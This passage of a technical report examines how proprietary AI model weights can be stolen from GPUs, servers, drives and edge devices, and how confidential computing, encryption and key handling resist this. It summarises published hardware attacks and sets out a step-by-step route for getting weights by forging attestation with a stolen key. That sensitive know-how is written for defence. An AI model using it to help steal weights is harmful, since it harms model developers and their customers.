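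NVIDIA reports smaller slowdowns for language models. It ran a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model at 8 bits on B300 GPUs with confidential mode on and off. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0 to 7.5 percent, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. NVIDIA's headline figure of 98 percent of normal performance describes the better cases. These results show that a large model can be served with link encryption without a large loss of throughput, but they don't measure the effect of HBM encryption, since NVIDIA documents none on the B300.

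Chip area therefore looks like a weak reason not to encrypt HBM, but it still seems unclear whether encryption would use too much power. A manufacturer could also make encryption optional and let operators decide whether the extra protection was worth the electricity.

### What independent researchers found

Besides reconstructing how the H100 starts up, Gu and colleagues, who work at IBM and Ohio State University, modified the open parts of NVIDIA's driver to watch data on its way between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU. They identified six kinds of traffic:

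| Traffic | What they found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Contents encrypted, most accompanying metadata in plaintext |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Timing can reveal the size of large transfers |
| Reports of memory errors | One position counter visible, low risk |
| Automatic movement of memory pages | Some command queues and completion signals unprotected |
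| Memory scrubbing | Commands signed but readable, completion signals unprotected |
| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The exposed metadata would let a malicious operator track which stage the GPU's work had reached. The operator might also make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands by changing the positions in a command queue. The researchers recommended encrypting this information and reported all their findings to NVIDIA. None of the leaks exposed model weights.

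The last row matters most to a model owner because it covers CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs, which normally carries the weights. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA's driver fetch the copy engines' keys and call standard encryption functions, as one would expect if it encrypted the weights. They couldn't inspect the code that decides what to encrypt, so they marked this path's security as unknown.

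The scrubbing result could matter when a GPU changes hands, because a forged completion signal might make the driver treat memory as erased when it wasn't. The researchers didn't demonstrate this attack or recover any data with it. The reset after a mode change wipes the memory separately, so a forged signal alone probably wouldn't expose the previous user's weights.

The study covered one H100 at a time because the test system didn't support confidential mode across several GPUs. Its results may not apply to encrypted NVLink on Blackwell or to Rubin's rack-wide system, and a limited search found no comparable independent analysis of either.

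Another weakness, according to NVIDIA's release notes, is that the software can't replace encryption keys during a session in the eight-GPU Hopper mode. The August 2025 release had the same limitation on Blackwell. Encrypting more data with one key gives an eavesdropper more material to analyze. NVIDIA warns that a sophisticated attacker could capture the encrypted traffic and try to break it, and advises operators of the Hopper mode to restart the virtual machine to get new keys. No known attack is practical against correctly used 256-bit AES, so this is a much smaller worry than plaintext in HBM.

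### What happens to the keys in a theft

Nertney and Mandakolathur state that the keys for the virtual machine and the GPU are temporary and the system destroys them when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. The host's software can't read the slots that hold the keys. A power cut should have the same effect as a shutdown or reset, because the driver and the GPU have to negotiate new keys at the next start.

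This also protects the second copy of the weights in host memory from a cold boot attack. The virtual machine's private memory is encrypted with a key held in the CPU, so even a perfect copy of the memory modules would be useless. Ordinary host memory outside the virtual machine isn't protected, so if software keeps a plaintext copy of the model there, the weights are still exposed.

Destroying the keys also protects recorded traffic. If an attacker recorded the PCIe link and then stole the GPU, the card would no longer contain the session keys needed to decrypt the recording. Extracting the GPU's identity key shouldn't help either, because the session keys come from a fresh key exchange.

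The weights in an H100's HBM aren't encrypted, so they stay readable after the keys are lost, for as long as the memory holds its charge. But a thief who kept the GPU powered and attached it to a new host couldn't simply open a new session, because the GPU can't negotiate a second set of keys until a reset has wiped its memory.

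## Tapping a machine that is still running

An attacker who gets to a running server has several advantages over someone with a stolen card. The memory still has power, so its contents don't fade. The processors still hold and constantly use the keys that a shutdown would destroy. Data keeps moving between the chips, where a device can record it. Because no hardware goes missing, the operator may not notice for weeks.

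A limited search found no published attack that read a large language model's weights out of a current datacenter accelerator this way. The most serious attacks steal keys without touching the accelerator. An attacker could use those keys to persuade a model's owner to send over the weights.

### Recording the PCIe link

A model's weights cross the PCIe link when the server loads them onto the GPU. In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) recorded this traffic and rebuilt complete models from it. They considered a company that licenses its model to customers inside a locked-down machine. The customer has the hardware and can submit inputs but can't open the model file.

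The researchers used a protocol analyzer, an instrument that engineers attach between two devices to debug the link. Such analyzers usually cost tens of thousands of dollars. The researchers first ran known models on their own equipment and noted which GPU program handled each type of layer. They then recorded the victim's traffic while it classified a single image, put the packets in order and discarded the 98 to 99 percent that were useless. They worked out the model's structure from the GPU programs in the recording, so they didn't need the description in host memory that investigators use to interpret a raw memory copy.

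The researchers tested three image classifiers on three consumer cards, the GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti. Each reconstruction took 5 to 17 minutes, and the copies were exactly as accurate as the originals on 10,000 test images.

Nobody appears to have repeated this attack on a datacenter accelerator, but current accelerators have the same weakness, because in ordinary mode they also receive their weights over PCIe in plaintext. A large model would be harder to capture, mainly because serving software loads the weights once and may then leave them in place for weeks, and the analyzer would have to be connected during a load. If eight GPUs each had their own link and received only their own shard, one analyzer would record an eighth of the model. The dummy traffic that CloakLM adds to the link might not hinder an attacker much, since Zhu and colleagues already had to filter out nearly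 everything they recorded.

The link encryption in NVIDIA's confidential mode does stop the attack in this form, because an analyzer would record only ciphertext.

### NVLink

Hopper's multi-GPU confidential mode leaves the NVLink connections between GPUs unencrypted. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, says a physical attack could expose the data crossing them. It adds that NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to find an NVLink analyzer. The attacker would probably also have to modify the circuit board, which might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice slower performance or corrupted data. The reply describes the mode as an explicit tradeoff between performance and security.

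These are practical obstacles that a well-funded attacker might overcome. We found no published recording of NVLink traffic, so we have no figure for the cost. Blackwell's multi-GPU mode encrypts NVLink traffic, which removes the problem for operators who use it.

### Why equal data gives equal ciphertext

Intel's and AMD's server CPUs encrypt a confidential virtual machine's memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext as long as the key doesn't change. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the encryption takes the physical address as an input, so identical data produces different ciphertext at different addresses.

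Suppose a device on the memory bus sees four writes. The ciphertexts here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Write | Address | Data (hidden from the device) | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 7 | K3 |
| Second | 100 | 9 | QT |
| Third | 100 | 7 | K3 |
| Fourth | 200 | 7 | M8 |

The first and third ciphertexts match, so the attacker knows that address 100 has gone back to its earlier value. If the attacker has worked out that the first value was 7, they also know that the third is 7, without breaking the encryption or finding its key.

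PCIe encryption avoids this by counting messages, but memory encryption would need to store a counter for every block. Intel's early SGX chips for consumer PCs varied the encryption with every write, but they protected only a few hundred megabytes. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) traces the weaker method to Intel's decision to support up to 1 TB of memory on servers.

Real memory encryption works on blocks of 16 bytes. A block can have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different values, so matching ciphertexts is useful only when the attacker can narrow down what the data might be. Cryptographic signing often allows this. The software splits a secret key into small chunks and uses each chunk to pick an entry from a table of precomputed numbers. Chuang and colleagues recorded the ciphertext of each entry as the software filled the table, and could then recognize which entry it picked. With four-bit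 chunks, for example, the table has 16 entries, and 64 lookups reveal a 256-bit key. They extracted an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation.

Model weights are much harder to recover with this method, because one block holds eight 16-bit weights and an attacker who doesn't know them has no short list of candidates to compare. They may not be entirely safe, though. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights using patterns in ciphertext. A server that runs its model on GPUs probably gives an attacker fewer such patterns, because its CPU handles the weights mainly while loading them.

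### Interposers on host memory

Since September 2025, researchers have published four attacks that use an interposer, a device fitted between a memory module and its slot. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system. On a server without confidential computing, that control would usually be enough to read the weights from host memory, so the interposer is useful mainly against servers with confidential computing turned on. Installing the interposer normally means switching the server off for a few minutes, after which the server runs again with the device inside.

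Battering RAM is an active attack: the device changes what the memory does. It behaves normally while the server starts, then redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). This lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, puts the cost of the device at under 50 euros.

WireTap observes data without altering it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that it extracted the key SGX uses for attestation, using second-hand electronics that cost less than $1,000. The extraction took under 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

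TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory in current servers. An earlier study had estimated that such a setup would cost around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from old test equipment for under $1,000. The setup could observe only one of at least 16 memory channels, so they used their control of the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reports that one version fits in a 17-inch briefcase.

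*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) is the first active attack on DDR5. It uses a small board that makes a memory module silently discard chosen writes. The CPU later reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly, and can't detect that it is out of date. TEE.fail had to slow the memory down, which an operator might notice, but DDRop runs at full speed.

| Attack | Memory | Hardware cost | CPU protection attacked | What the researchers obtained |
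|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX | Attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | On TDX, plaintext memory and forged attestation |

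None of the four reads an accelerator's memory, though TEE.fail also defeated attestation for NVIDIA GPUs.

DDRop is the most worrying attack for weights in host memory. On Intel TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used it to tamper with the tables that determine which memory a virtual machine can reach. They then switched another virtual machine into debug mode and copied its memory in plaintext. Each attempt to switch modes had a 50% chance of success. Afterward they restored the original data, so the victim kept running with a valid attestation status.

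A copy made while the virtual machine was loading the weights could contain the whole model, not just one GPU's shard. It might also contain the key to the encrypted weights file. Neither of the team's case studies involved a GPU or a language model, so this consequence is likely but not demonstrated.

The debug attack works only in TDX's default mode, logical integrity. Intel also offers a cryptographic integrity mode that prevents one virtual machine from tampering with another's memory this way. Even in that mode, the researchers could start their own virtual machine and forge the measurement that identifies its software. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

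### From a stolen key to the whole model

An owner who releases the weights' key after attestation relies on nobody being able to sign a false report. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker could obtain the weights as follows:

1. The attacker extracts the attestation key from a genuine, fully updated Intel server, which could be one the attacker bought.
2. On another computer with no protection, the attacker writes a report stating that it runs the approved software inside TDX. The report includes a temporary encryption key that the attacker made.
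3. The attacker signs the report using the stolen key and sends it to the owner's key broker.
4. The broker finds a valid signature and the expected measurements. It encrypts the weights' key with the attacker's temporary key and sends it back.
5. The attacker decrypts the weights' key, and then the weights.

The broker may also ask for a report from an NVIDIA GPU. Goodin explains that these reports aren't tied to a particular virtual machine, so an attacker can "borrow" one from a genuine GPU elsewhere. A fresh challenge from the broker may not prevent this, because the attacker can forward the challenge to that GPU.

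Chuang and colleagues demonstrated most of this sequence. They ran a chatbot interface and a programming notebook without any hardware protection, and both still passed NVIDIA's attestation. They didn't persuade a model developer to release secret weights. The attack would fail if the broker accepted only previously known machines.

If it worked, the attacker would get much more than a stolen card could provide. The weights would arrive as a complete file with no bit errors, and the attacker wouldn't need to enter the owner's building or read any HBM.

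Attestation doesn't show where a machine is, so Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that it is in a secure cloud facility, or accepting only individual CPUs known to be in safe places. The WireTap team gave similar advice, quoted in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organization vouch for its own machines as well. None of these measures would fully protect against an insider who could fit an interposer to an approved server.

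A related weakness became public in July 2026. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes attacks in which a client checks a genuine server but then encrypts its data for a malicious one. If the client is a model owner, that data could be the weights. Researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attacks.

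### Software attacks and fixes in 2026

Some attacks published in 2026 achieve similar results on AMD servers without an interposer. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one that misconfigures the connections inside the CPU while the server starts. A malicious operator could then read a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation. The attack succeeded every time on AMD's Zen 5 server CPUs.

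In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) attacked the same internal connections by redirecting the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, again leaving important protections uninitialized. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) attacks attestation directly, using software to extract the secret seed used to derive the attestation keys of AMD's older EPYC Milan processors.

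AMD gave Fabricked an official vulnerability number and released firmware updates. Interposers are harder to counter because the weakness is in the memory encryption hardware. Intel has indicated that it can't change that hardware with a microcode update, according to Chuang and colleagues. *TEE Anchor* calls it unrealistic in 2026 to wait for a robust hardware fix.

To hide the repeated ciphertexts, TEE.fail suggests having software add a 64-bit counter to every 64 bits of data, so that no two blocks are the same. This doubles the memory the data takes up, which is trivial for a key but would turn 70 GB of weights into 140 GB. The counter also wouldn't stop DDRop, which relies on old data that still decrypts correctly.

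### Electromagnetic measurement

A working chip gives off faint electromagnetic signals that vary with the numbers it processes. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used these signals to recover weights from two small NVIDIA computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. They needed to open the device, place a probe near the chip and record it running the model many times. They also had to know the model's architecture and inputs, and have an identical device to practice on. The attack requires laboratory equipment that many universities own. The paper gives no total cost.

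The attack works because a GPU adds up a layer's products in steps. Each partial sum depends on the previous sum, the inputs and one or a few weights. The researchers tried different guesses for a weight, calculated how the signal should vary across many inputs for each guess, and found that the correct one best matched their recordings.

Collecting recordings from the Jetson Nano took ten days, and aligning them took another one or two. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) puts the number of recordings at about 15 million. Recovering each 16-bit weight then took six minutes. On the newer Orin Nano, collection and alignment took a day each, and recovering each 8-bit weight took five minutes.

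At the 16-bit rate, a 70-billion-parameter model would take

70 × 10⁹ weights × 6 minutes = 4.2 × 10¹¹ minutes ≈ 800,000 years

This figure is only a rough measure of the gap. Horvath and colleagues say the process is highly parallelizable, and a million computers each working at the same rate would reduce 800,000 years to about ten months. Four-bit weights have only 16 possible values, so they might take less time to guess.

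Other differences would make the attack harder. The Jetson Nano has one streaming multiprocessor (Nvidia's name for a processing block), the Orin Nano has eight, and the module version of the H100 has 132, all of which add to the noise. A heat sink or cold plate also covers the H100 chip. The attacker can't recover all the layers in parallel, because testing guesses for one layer requires knowing the output of the layer before it. BarraCUDA is a real concern for a small model in a camera or a drone, but nobody has shown that it works on a datacenter accelerator.

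### The dispute over physical attacks

Intel and AMD say that interposers are outside their products' threat models, the sets of attacks they promise to resist. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* takes the same position on Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change the company's earlier position. Both companies responded to DDRop in the same way in 2026.

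Intel's spokesman told Goodin that fuller protection would involve "significant trade-offs" in the total cost of owning a server. NVIDIA said that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs.

Critics say the chipmakers and their customers led people to expect more. Goodin found that NVIDIA had advertised protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and that Meta and Anthropic had made similar statements about confidential computing. Security researcher HD Moore told Goodin it was surprising that Intel and AMD would rule out physical access "when it's the entire point". De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that a rogue technician, someone tampering with a shipment, or a government with a legal order could get the brief access DDRop needs.

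The critics have the better case against NVIDIA. Nertney and Mandakolathur's goals include preventing interposers on PCIe and DDR memory from leaking data or code. NVIDIA controls the PCIe encryption, but it depends on Intel or AMD to protect the DDR memory, and neither promises to stop an interposer there. A customer who read only NVIDIA's white paper would expect protection that the complete system doesn't have.

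The case against AMD is weaker when the concern is theft. AMD told Goodin that SEV-SNP can mitigate offline attacks such as cold boot, but doesn't cover devices on the memory bus while a virtual machine runs. The distinction matters because a thief who reads a stolen module once can't watch ciphertexts repeat. Goodin lists Cloudflare among the companies making misleading claims because it said AMD's memory encryption protects data on a stolen server. Cloudflare's claim seems reasonable if the server was off and nobody had tapped it beforehand.

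Companies sometimes fix vulnerabilities even when they consider the attack out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that needs physical access and falls outside the company's threat model, but AMD released firmware fixes for it in December 2025. AMD is also adding physical protection to a version of its Versal processors. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes a second piece of silicon that detects tampering and stops the chip from starting. These are not datacenter GPUs, and AMD doesn't expect to have samples until the second half of 2027.

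## What else leaves with the hardware

A GPU's memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but a server's drives keep theirs. A thief who takes a whole server may therefore get a complete model without attacking the GPUs, and may also find access keys to models stored elsewhere.

### Copies on the drives

According to NVIDIA, the DGX H100 has two 1.92 TB drives for the operating system and eight 3.84 TB drives for cached data. The eight cache drives hold 30.72 TB in total, enough for 61 copies of a one-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter, so old versions of a model can accumulate on them.

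Operators keep models on local drives because loading hundreds of gigabytes over a network at every restart is slow. Servers can also cache files automatically. The DGX H100 comes with cachefilesd, a Linux program that manages local copies of files the server reads from network storage. The weights may therefore be on the server's own drives even if the operator thinks they exist only on a central file server.

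Training servers write checkpoints, which are saved states that let a run resume after a failure. Training typically uses 16 bytes of memory per parameter. A full checkpoint usually includes the optimizer state but not the gradients, so it takes up to 14 bytes per parameter, or 980 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model. In a large cluster, each server may save only its own part, so one server's drives might hold only a fraction of the model.

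Swap space, the part of a drive where the operating system puts data when host memory runs short, is less likely to hold a whole model. Linux doesn't need to swap out data it can reread from the original file, so weights reach swap mainly when a program has made its own copy of them in memory. Many operators also turn swap off on AI servers. Crash dumps carry a similar risk, because a server that fails may save some of its host memory to a drive for engineers to study.

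Some teams put the weights inside a container image, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. Every server that has run the image may keep a copy. Container images consist of layers, and deleting a file in a later layer only hides it, so the weights can remain in an image that appears not to contain them. Backups add more copies, sometimes on a machine in the same room as the original.

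Deleting a model doesn't reliably remove it from a drive either. The operating system usually erases only its record of where the file was, and the data stays until something overwrites it or the drive clears the space. NVIDIA provides a procedure for wiping a DGX H100's drives and describes it as more secure than deleting files or reformatting.

A server with no weights on its drives may still store a password, token or private key for the place where it gets them. A thief who finds this credential could download the current model, and later versions too, until the owner revokes it. It might give access to every model the company has, even if the stolen drive is too small to hold them. Much depends on the store's other checks. For example, the credential won't work from outside the company's internal network if the store only accepts connections from within it.

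### What disk encryption protects

Disk encryption makes a drive unreadable without its key, so it protects drives that are stolen, sent back for repair or thrown away, as long as the key doesn't go with them. It doesn't stop someone who has broken into a running server, because the server has already unlocked the drive.

The cache drives in a DGX H100 are self-encrypting: a circuit in each drive encrypts everything the drive writes. This doesn't protect the data until an administrator sets a password and turns on locking. NVIDIA's *Managing Self-Encrypting Drives* describes software that does both. After that, each drive locks itself when it loses power, whether the server shut down or someone pulled the drive out.

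When power returns after a cut, the server loads its main file system, and the software then supplies the passwords to unlock the drives. This saves data center staff from typing eight passwords after every power cut. But if a thief takes the whole server and plugs it in, the software will unlock the drives for the thief as well.

By default, NVIDIA's software keeps the drive passwords in a vault on the server's file system. The vault has its own password, but the server can open it unattended, so whatever it needs to open the vault is presumably also on the server. The software can't manage the operating system's drives, even if they are self-encrypting. Unless the operator encrypts those drives some other way, the passwords for the locked drives are stored on an unlocked one, perhaps with the credentials for the remote store.

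The software can instead store the vault and the drive passwords in the server's TPM (Trusted Platform Module), a small security chip. NVIDIA prefers this option because the vault then survives a reinstallation of the operating system. A TPM is also harder to read than a file. It can be set to release a key only if the startup software is unchanged, which would hinder a thief who modified the system drive. NVIDIA's instructions don't mention this setting. Because the TPM is part of the server, a thief who steals the server and starts it unchanged will still get unlocked drives, and will only have to get past the login screen.

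| Where the drive's key is | Thief takes only the data drives | Thief takes the whole server |
|---|---|---|
| In a file on the unencrypted system drive | Protected | Probably exposed |
| In the TPM, released at every start | Protected | Drives unlock; the thief still has to get past the login |
| In an administrator's memory | Protected | Protected if the server was off |
| On a key server that answers only on the internal network | Protected | Protected unless the thief can reach that network |

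The last arrangement suits a data center best because servers can restart unattended only while they are in the building. Releasing the key only after attestation follows the same principle with stricter checks.

### What an accelerator card remembers

A GPU card has a few components that keep data without power. Some manufacturers publish statements of volatility, which list the memories in a product and whether each keeps its contents when switched off. A limited search found no public statement for a datacenter GPU, so information about what these components hold has to come from documents about similar products and from NVIDIA's technical material.

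Dell's *Statement of Volatility* for the Precision 3680 workstation lists 64 MB of permanent memory for the graphics card's startup firmware and describes it as not accessible to users for storing data. Even if someone filled all 64 MB with weights, that would be about a thousandth of a 62.5 GB shard.

NVIDIA's cards also have an InfoROM, a small permanent store for settings and records. NVIDIA's *Data Persistence* explains that the InfoROM keeps its contents between restarts. NVIDIA's programming documentation lists a part number, a configuration and a "blackbox" record among those contents. Error records can show when a card had a memory fault. They might help an investigator work out a recovered card's history, but they don't contain the data that was in the faulty memory.

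Another rewritable memory on the H100 holds the public half of the card's identity key and the confidential mode setting, according to *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a presentation by NVIDIA and Microsoft (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023). The fuses that hold the private half also record security settings, such as whether the debug port works. Fuses can be programmed after the card leaves the factory, and NVIDIA describes diagnostics that do this to permanently switch off a faulty memory channel in a Hopper GPU. Older drivers aren't designed to handle this change and may fail the repaired card's attestation, so a failed check on a recovered GPU doesn't prove that someone tampered with it.

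| Part of the card | What it holds | Can it hold a user's data? |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware flash | Startup code | Not in normal use |
| InfoROM | Part number, settings, error records | None documented |
| Other rewritable memory (H100) | Confidential mode setting, public identity key | None documented |
| Fuses | Private identity key, security settings, memory repairs | No |
| HBM or GDDR | Weights, activations, KV cache | Yes, until it fades |

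Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud state in their slides that resetting an H100 clears all of its memory, whether or not confidential mode was on, and that the host can't reach the memory over PCIe until the clearing is finished. If so, a thief couldn't recover leftover weights by resetting the GPU, even in ordinary mode. This is the manufacturer's description from 2023, and I found no independent test of it, but it is more specific than anything else available about ordinary mode.

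NVIDIA's *Media Retention Services* (2023) describes a paid service that lets owners of DGX A100 and H100 systems keep failed drives, or any failed component, instead of returning them, because "system memory" may hold sensitive data. The service shows that some customers want to be careful, but it is poor evidence that a GPU retains anything, since a company can sell reassurance without establishing that the risk exists.

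### Other memories in the server

Servers are more worrying. Dell's *Statement of Volatility* for the PowerEdge XE8545, a server for A100 accelerators, lists dozens of memories that keep their contents without power. Most hold firmware or part numbers, but the exceptions include a TPM that stores encryption keys, an internal USB drive that programs can write to, and a storage controller with 8 GB of backup flash.

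The controller, which manages the server's drives, has 4 GB of working memory that holds data on its way to them. If the power fails, as it would when a thief pulls the plug, the controller copies this data to flash memory so that it isn't lost. Drives that encrypt their own data do so only after receiving it, so up to 4 GB might be left in the flash in plaintext even if every drive is locked. That would be less than 1 percent of a 500 GB model, and the controller would have to be handling the weights when the power failed.

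Dell's table lists "No" under whether user programs can write to this flash during normal operation. That is correct, because data is copied to the flash only in a power failure, but a reader who looked only at that column would conclude that the flash never holds user data. Cisco is clearer about its own servers, stating that most of their permanent memories contain no customer information but warning that a similar storage cache may hold part of a user's data.

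The cold boot experiments disprove the claim in both Dell documents that volatile memory loses its data immediately. The XE8545 statement also leaves out optional parts that aren't soldered to the motherboard, so an operator who relies on it would need separate documents for the accelerators.

### Edge devices

Some products are deployed with their weights within an attacker's reach. An edge device is usually unguarded, and it has to store its weights where they survive a power cut so that it can restart by itself.

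In a robot that uses NVIDIA's Jetson Thor module, the model's files would normally be on a drive attached to the board underneath the module. NVIDIA (2025) lists 128 GB of ordinary memory on the module itself, which loses its contents when the power goes off, along with 64 MB of flash for startup code and 256 bytes for information about the module. It describes no mass storage there. Someone who unplugs only the module therefore gets almost nothing, because the files stay in the robot.

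Small desktop AI computers hold both the GPU and the storage drive in one box. In the forum thread *Guide on how to enable full disk encryption on AI TOP ATOM*, the owner of a Gigabyte machine with a 4 TB drive reports seeing no prompt about encryption during setup. According to a reply, the owner can turn it on by setting a password in the firmware menu. Other units may ship differently, so a company that puts proprietary weights on such machines should check each one for disk encryption.

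Encrypting the drive doesn't protect weights that are unencrypted in a running device's memory, which is where the cold boot attack on a Raspberry Pi recovered them. *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) demonstrated a simpler attack on the Jetson AGX Xavier, an older edge computer whose CPU and AI processor share one main memory. A program with administrator rights read another program's weights directly from that memory, without needing a software vulnerability. It recovered every byte of three small models, two for images and one for text.

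An administrator could usually copy the model's file, so this result matters most for products that encrypt the file and rely on the running program to keep the weights secret.

### Tessera: decrypting weights on the way to the processor

Naskar's proposed solution, Tessera, keeps the weights encrypted in main memory as well. A small circuit between the memory and the AI processor decrypts them 64 bytes at a time as the processor fetches them. Only the part of the model in use exists as plaintext, and only in the AI processor's SRAM, which the CPU can't read.

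The AES key that decrypts the weights reaches the decryption circuit in three steps. The manufacturer gives each device its own pair of RSA keys and burns the private one into fuses. The model's developer encrypts the weights with the AES key, then uses the device's public key to encrypt both the AES key and a fingerprint of the approved application's signing certificate. When the application starts, a secure part of the chip recovers the AES key, checks the application against the fingerprint, and passes the key to the decryption circuit over internal wiring, so the key never enters main memory.

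Tessera decrypts quickly because it can start before the data arrives. It uses AES in counter mode, which works like a memory scrambler except that nobody can predict the stream of bits without the key:

counter = model's random number (96 bits), then memory address ÷ 64 (32 bits)

keystream = AES(key, counter)

weights = encrypted data XOR keystream

The circuit receives the address as soon as the processor requests the data, so it can compute the keystream while the memory is still responding. Naskar measured memory delays of 39 to 72 nanoseconds on three computers, whose ordinary CPUs computed the keystream in 4 to 17 nanoseconds. Only the final XOR adds delay. The projected loss is 1.6 percent of memory bandwidth. On the Xavier, a circuit that waited for the data before starting AES would lose 28 percent of bandwidth.

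These are projections, since nobody has built the chip. The paper also compares Tessera with encryption that must fetch a whole 4 KB page at a time, which would multiply the traffic for a 128-byte read by 32. AMD's and Intel's CPUs encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks, so they don't have this problem, although the paper attributes it to them. Tessera's advantage over them is therefore much smaller than the comparison suggests.

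The published design has gaps too. AES produces 16 bytes from each counter value, so a 64-byte fetch needs four different values, but the formula supplies only one. Using the same 16 bytes four times would reveal how the four pieces of data differ. Using two bits of the address field to number the pieces would fix this but reduce the largest supported model from 256 to 64 GiB. The counter also depends on the physical address, and Naskar doesn't explain how a developer who encrypts a model in advance would know where each device will load it.

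Naskar also acknowledges that Tessera hides the weights but can't detect changes to them. Someone who can write to the memory could flip chosen bits and make the model malfunction, which is dangerous in a car but doesn't help a thief copy the model. Tessera also isn't designed to stop attackers who open the chip, disturb its power supply or measure its emissions.

Like the DGX, Tessera stores its key in the device it protects. A DGX gives the decrypted files to its operating system, which can copy them anywhere, but Tessera would release the plaintext only to the AI processor. A thief could still switch on a Tessera-protected device and use the model, but couldn't easily extract it and run it on other hardware.

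Naskar's power estimate is also useful for datacenter GPUs. It assumes that encryption uses half a picojoule per bit in an older manufacturing process. At that rate, encrypting all the traffic to a Rubin GPU's HBM would take about 88 watts, roughly in the middle of the 18 to 176 watt range that made HBM encryption hard to judge.

### Models on customers' premises

Banks, hospitals and governments sometimes want to run a proprietary model on servers in their own buildings. The developer then has to protect the weights from the customer, who can examine the server for months without having to steal it. Ordinary drive encryption offers little protection if the customer's staff administer the machine.

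Confidential computing is the main technical protection. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud note that a software company can write its application to run only when confidential mode is on. NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal, a current example, covers customers' own servers. The customer's technicians are harder to defend against than a thief because they have all the time they need to fit an interposer to the host memory.

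### Chips with the weights built in

A chip can also store a model permanently, either in flash memory that also does the computation or in wiring fixed during manufacture. The processor then doesn't have to fetch the weights from separate memory, which saves time and energy. A limited search found no manufacturer's document on how such a chip protects its weights, so the risk has to be judged from the design.

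It doesn't matter how long a stolen chip of this kind has been without power. A laboratory could open it a year later and, if the weights are wired in, remove the layers one by one and photograph them under an electron microscope. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter has 32 billion bits to read, and the laboratory would also have to work out how the wiring represents them. That would be slow and expensive, but the laboratory could use as many identical chips as it needed, since they all hold the same model. The developer couldn't replace the weights in chips already sold. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by building in an open-weight model, whose weights are already public.

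### One GPU or the whole server

Suppose a DGX H100 is running a one-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, split evenly over its eight GPUs. The server has cached the 500 GB model on its data drives, and drive locking is off. One thief removes a single GPU, another takes the whole server, and both examine what they have a day later.

| | One GPU | Complete server |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in GPU memory before the theft | 62.5 GB | 500 GB |
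| Weights in GPU memory a day later | None | None |
| Weights on drives | None | 500 GB, complete |
| Description of the model's layers | None | Normally stored with the weights |
| Equipment needed to read the weights | No known method works | An ordinary computer |
| Credentials | The GPU's own identity key, locked in fuses | Possibly access to the remote weight store |
| Customers' conversations | None | Any that the server logged |

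The second thief has eight times as many GPUs, but none of them helps expose the weights. The thief could get the weights by taking only the eight cache drives, which fit in a bag, and leaving the rest of the 130 kg server behind.

Even a single drive would be more useful than the GPU to someone who wanted the model. The DGX spreads each large file across all eight cache drives in small strips, so one drive holds about 62.5 GB of this model, as much as one GPU held while running. The strips would be hard to use without the other seven drives, but would still be readable months later.

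If the operator had turned on drive locking, the thief could not read the loose drives, but the complete server might still unlock them at the next start.

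## Preparing for a theft and judging one afterwards

An operator can do little to protect the data on a stolen server's drives, because its safety depends on whether the drives were already locked. Investigators can easily establish which weights the server held and when it lost power if someone kept records, but may be unable to otherwise.

### Measures to take before a theft

The easiest measure is to record which model, version and shard each accelerator holds. The serving software already has this information, so the operator only has to save it, along with the serial numbers of the server and its GPUs, whenever the software loads or moves a model. If 10,000 GPUs reload once a day and each entry takes 200 bytes, the record grows by 2 MB a day. After a theft, the operator can use it to determine what a missing card held and whether several small losses add up to a complete model. A thief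 could also use it to locate the shards they still need, so it belongs on a separate system that few people can read.

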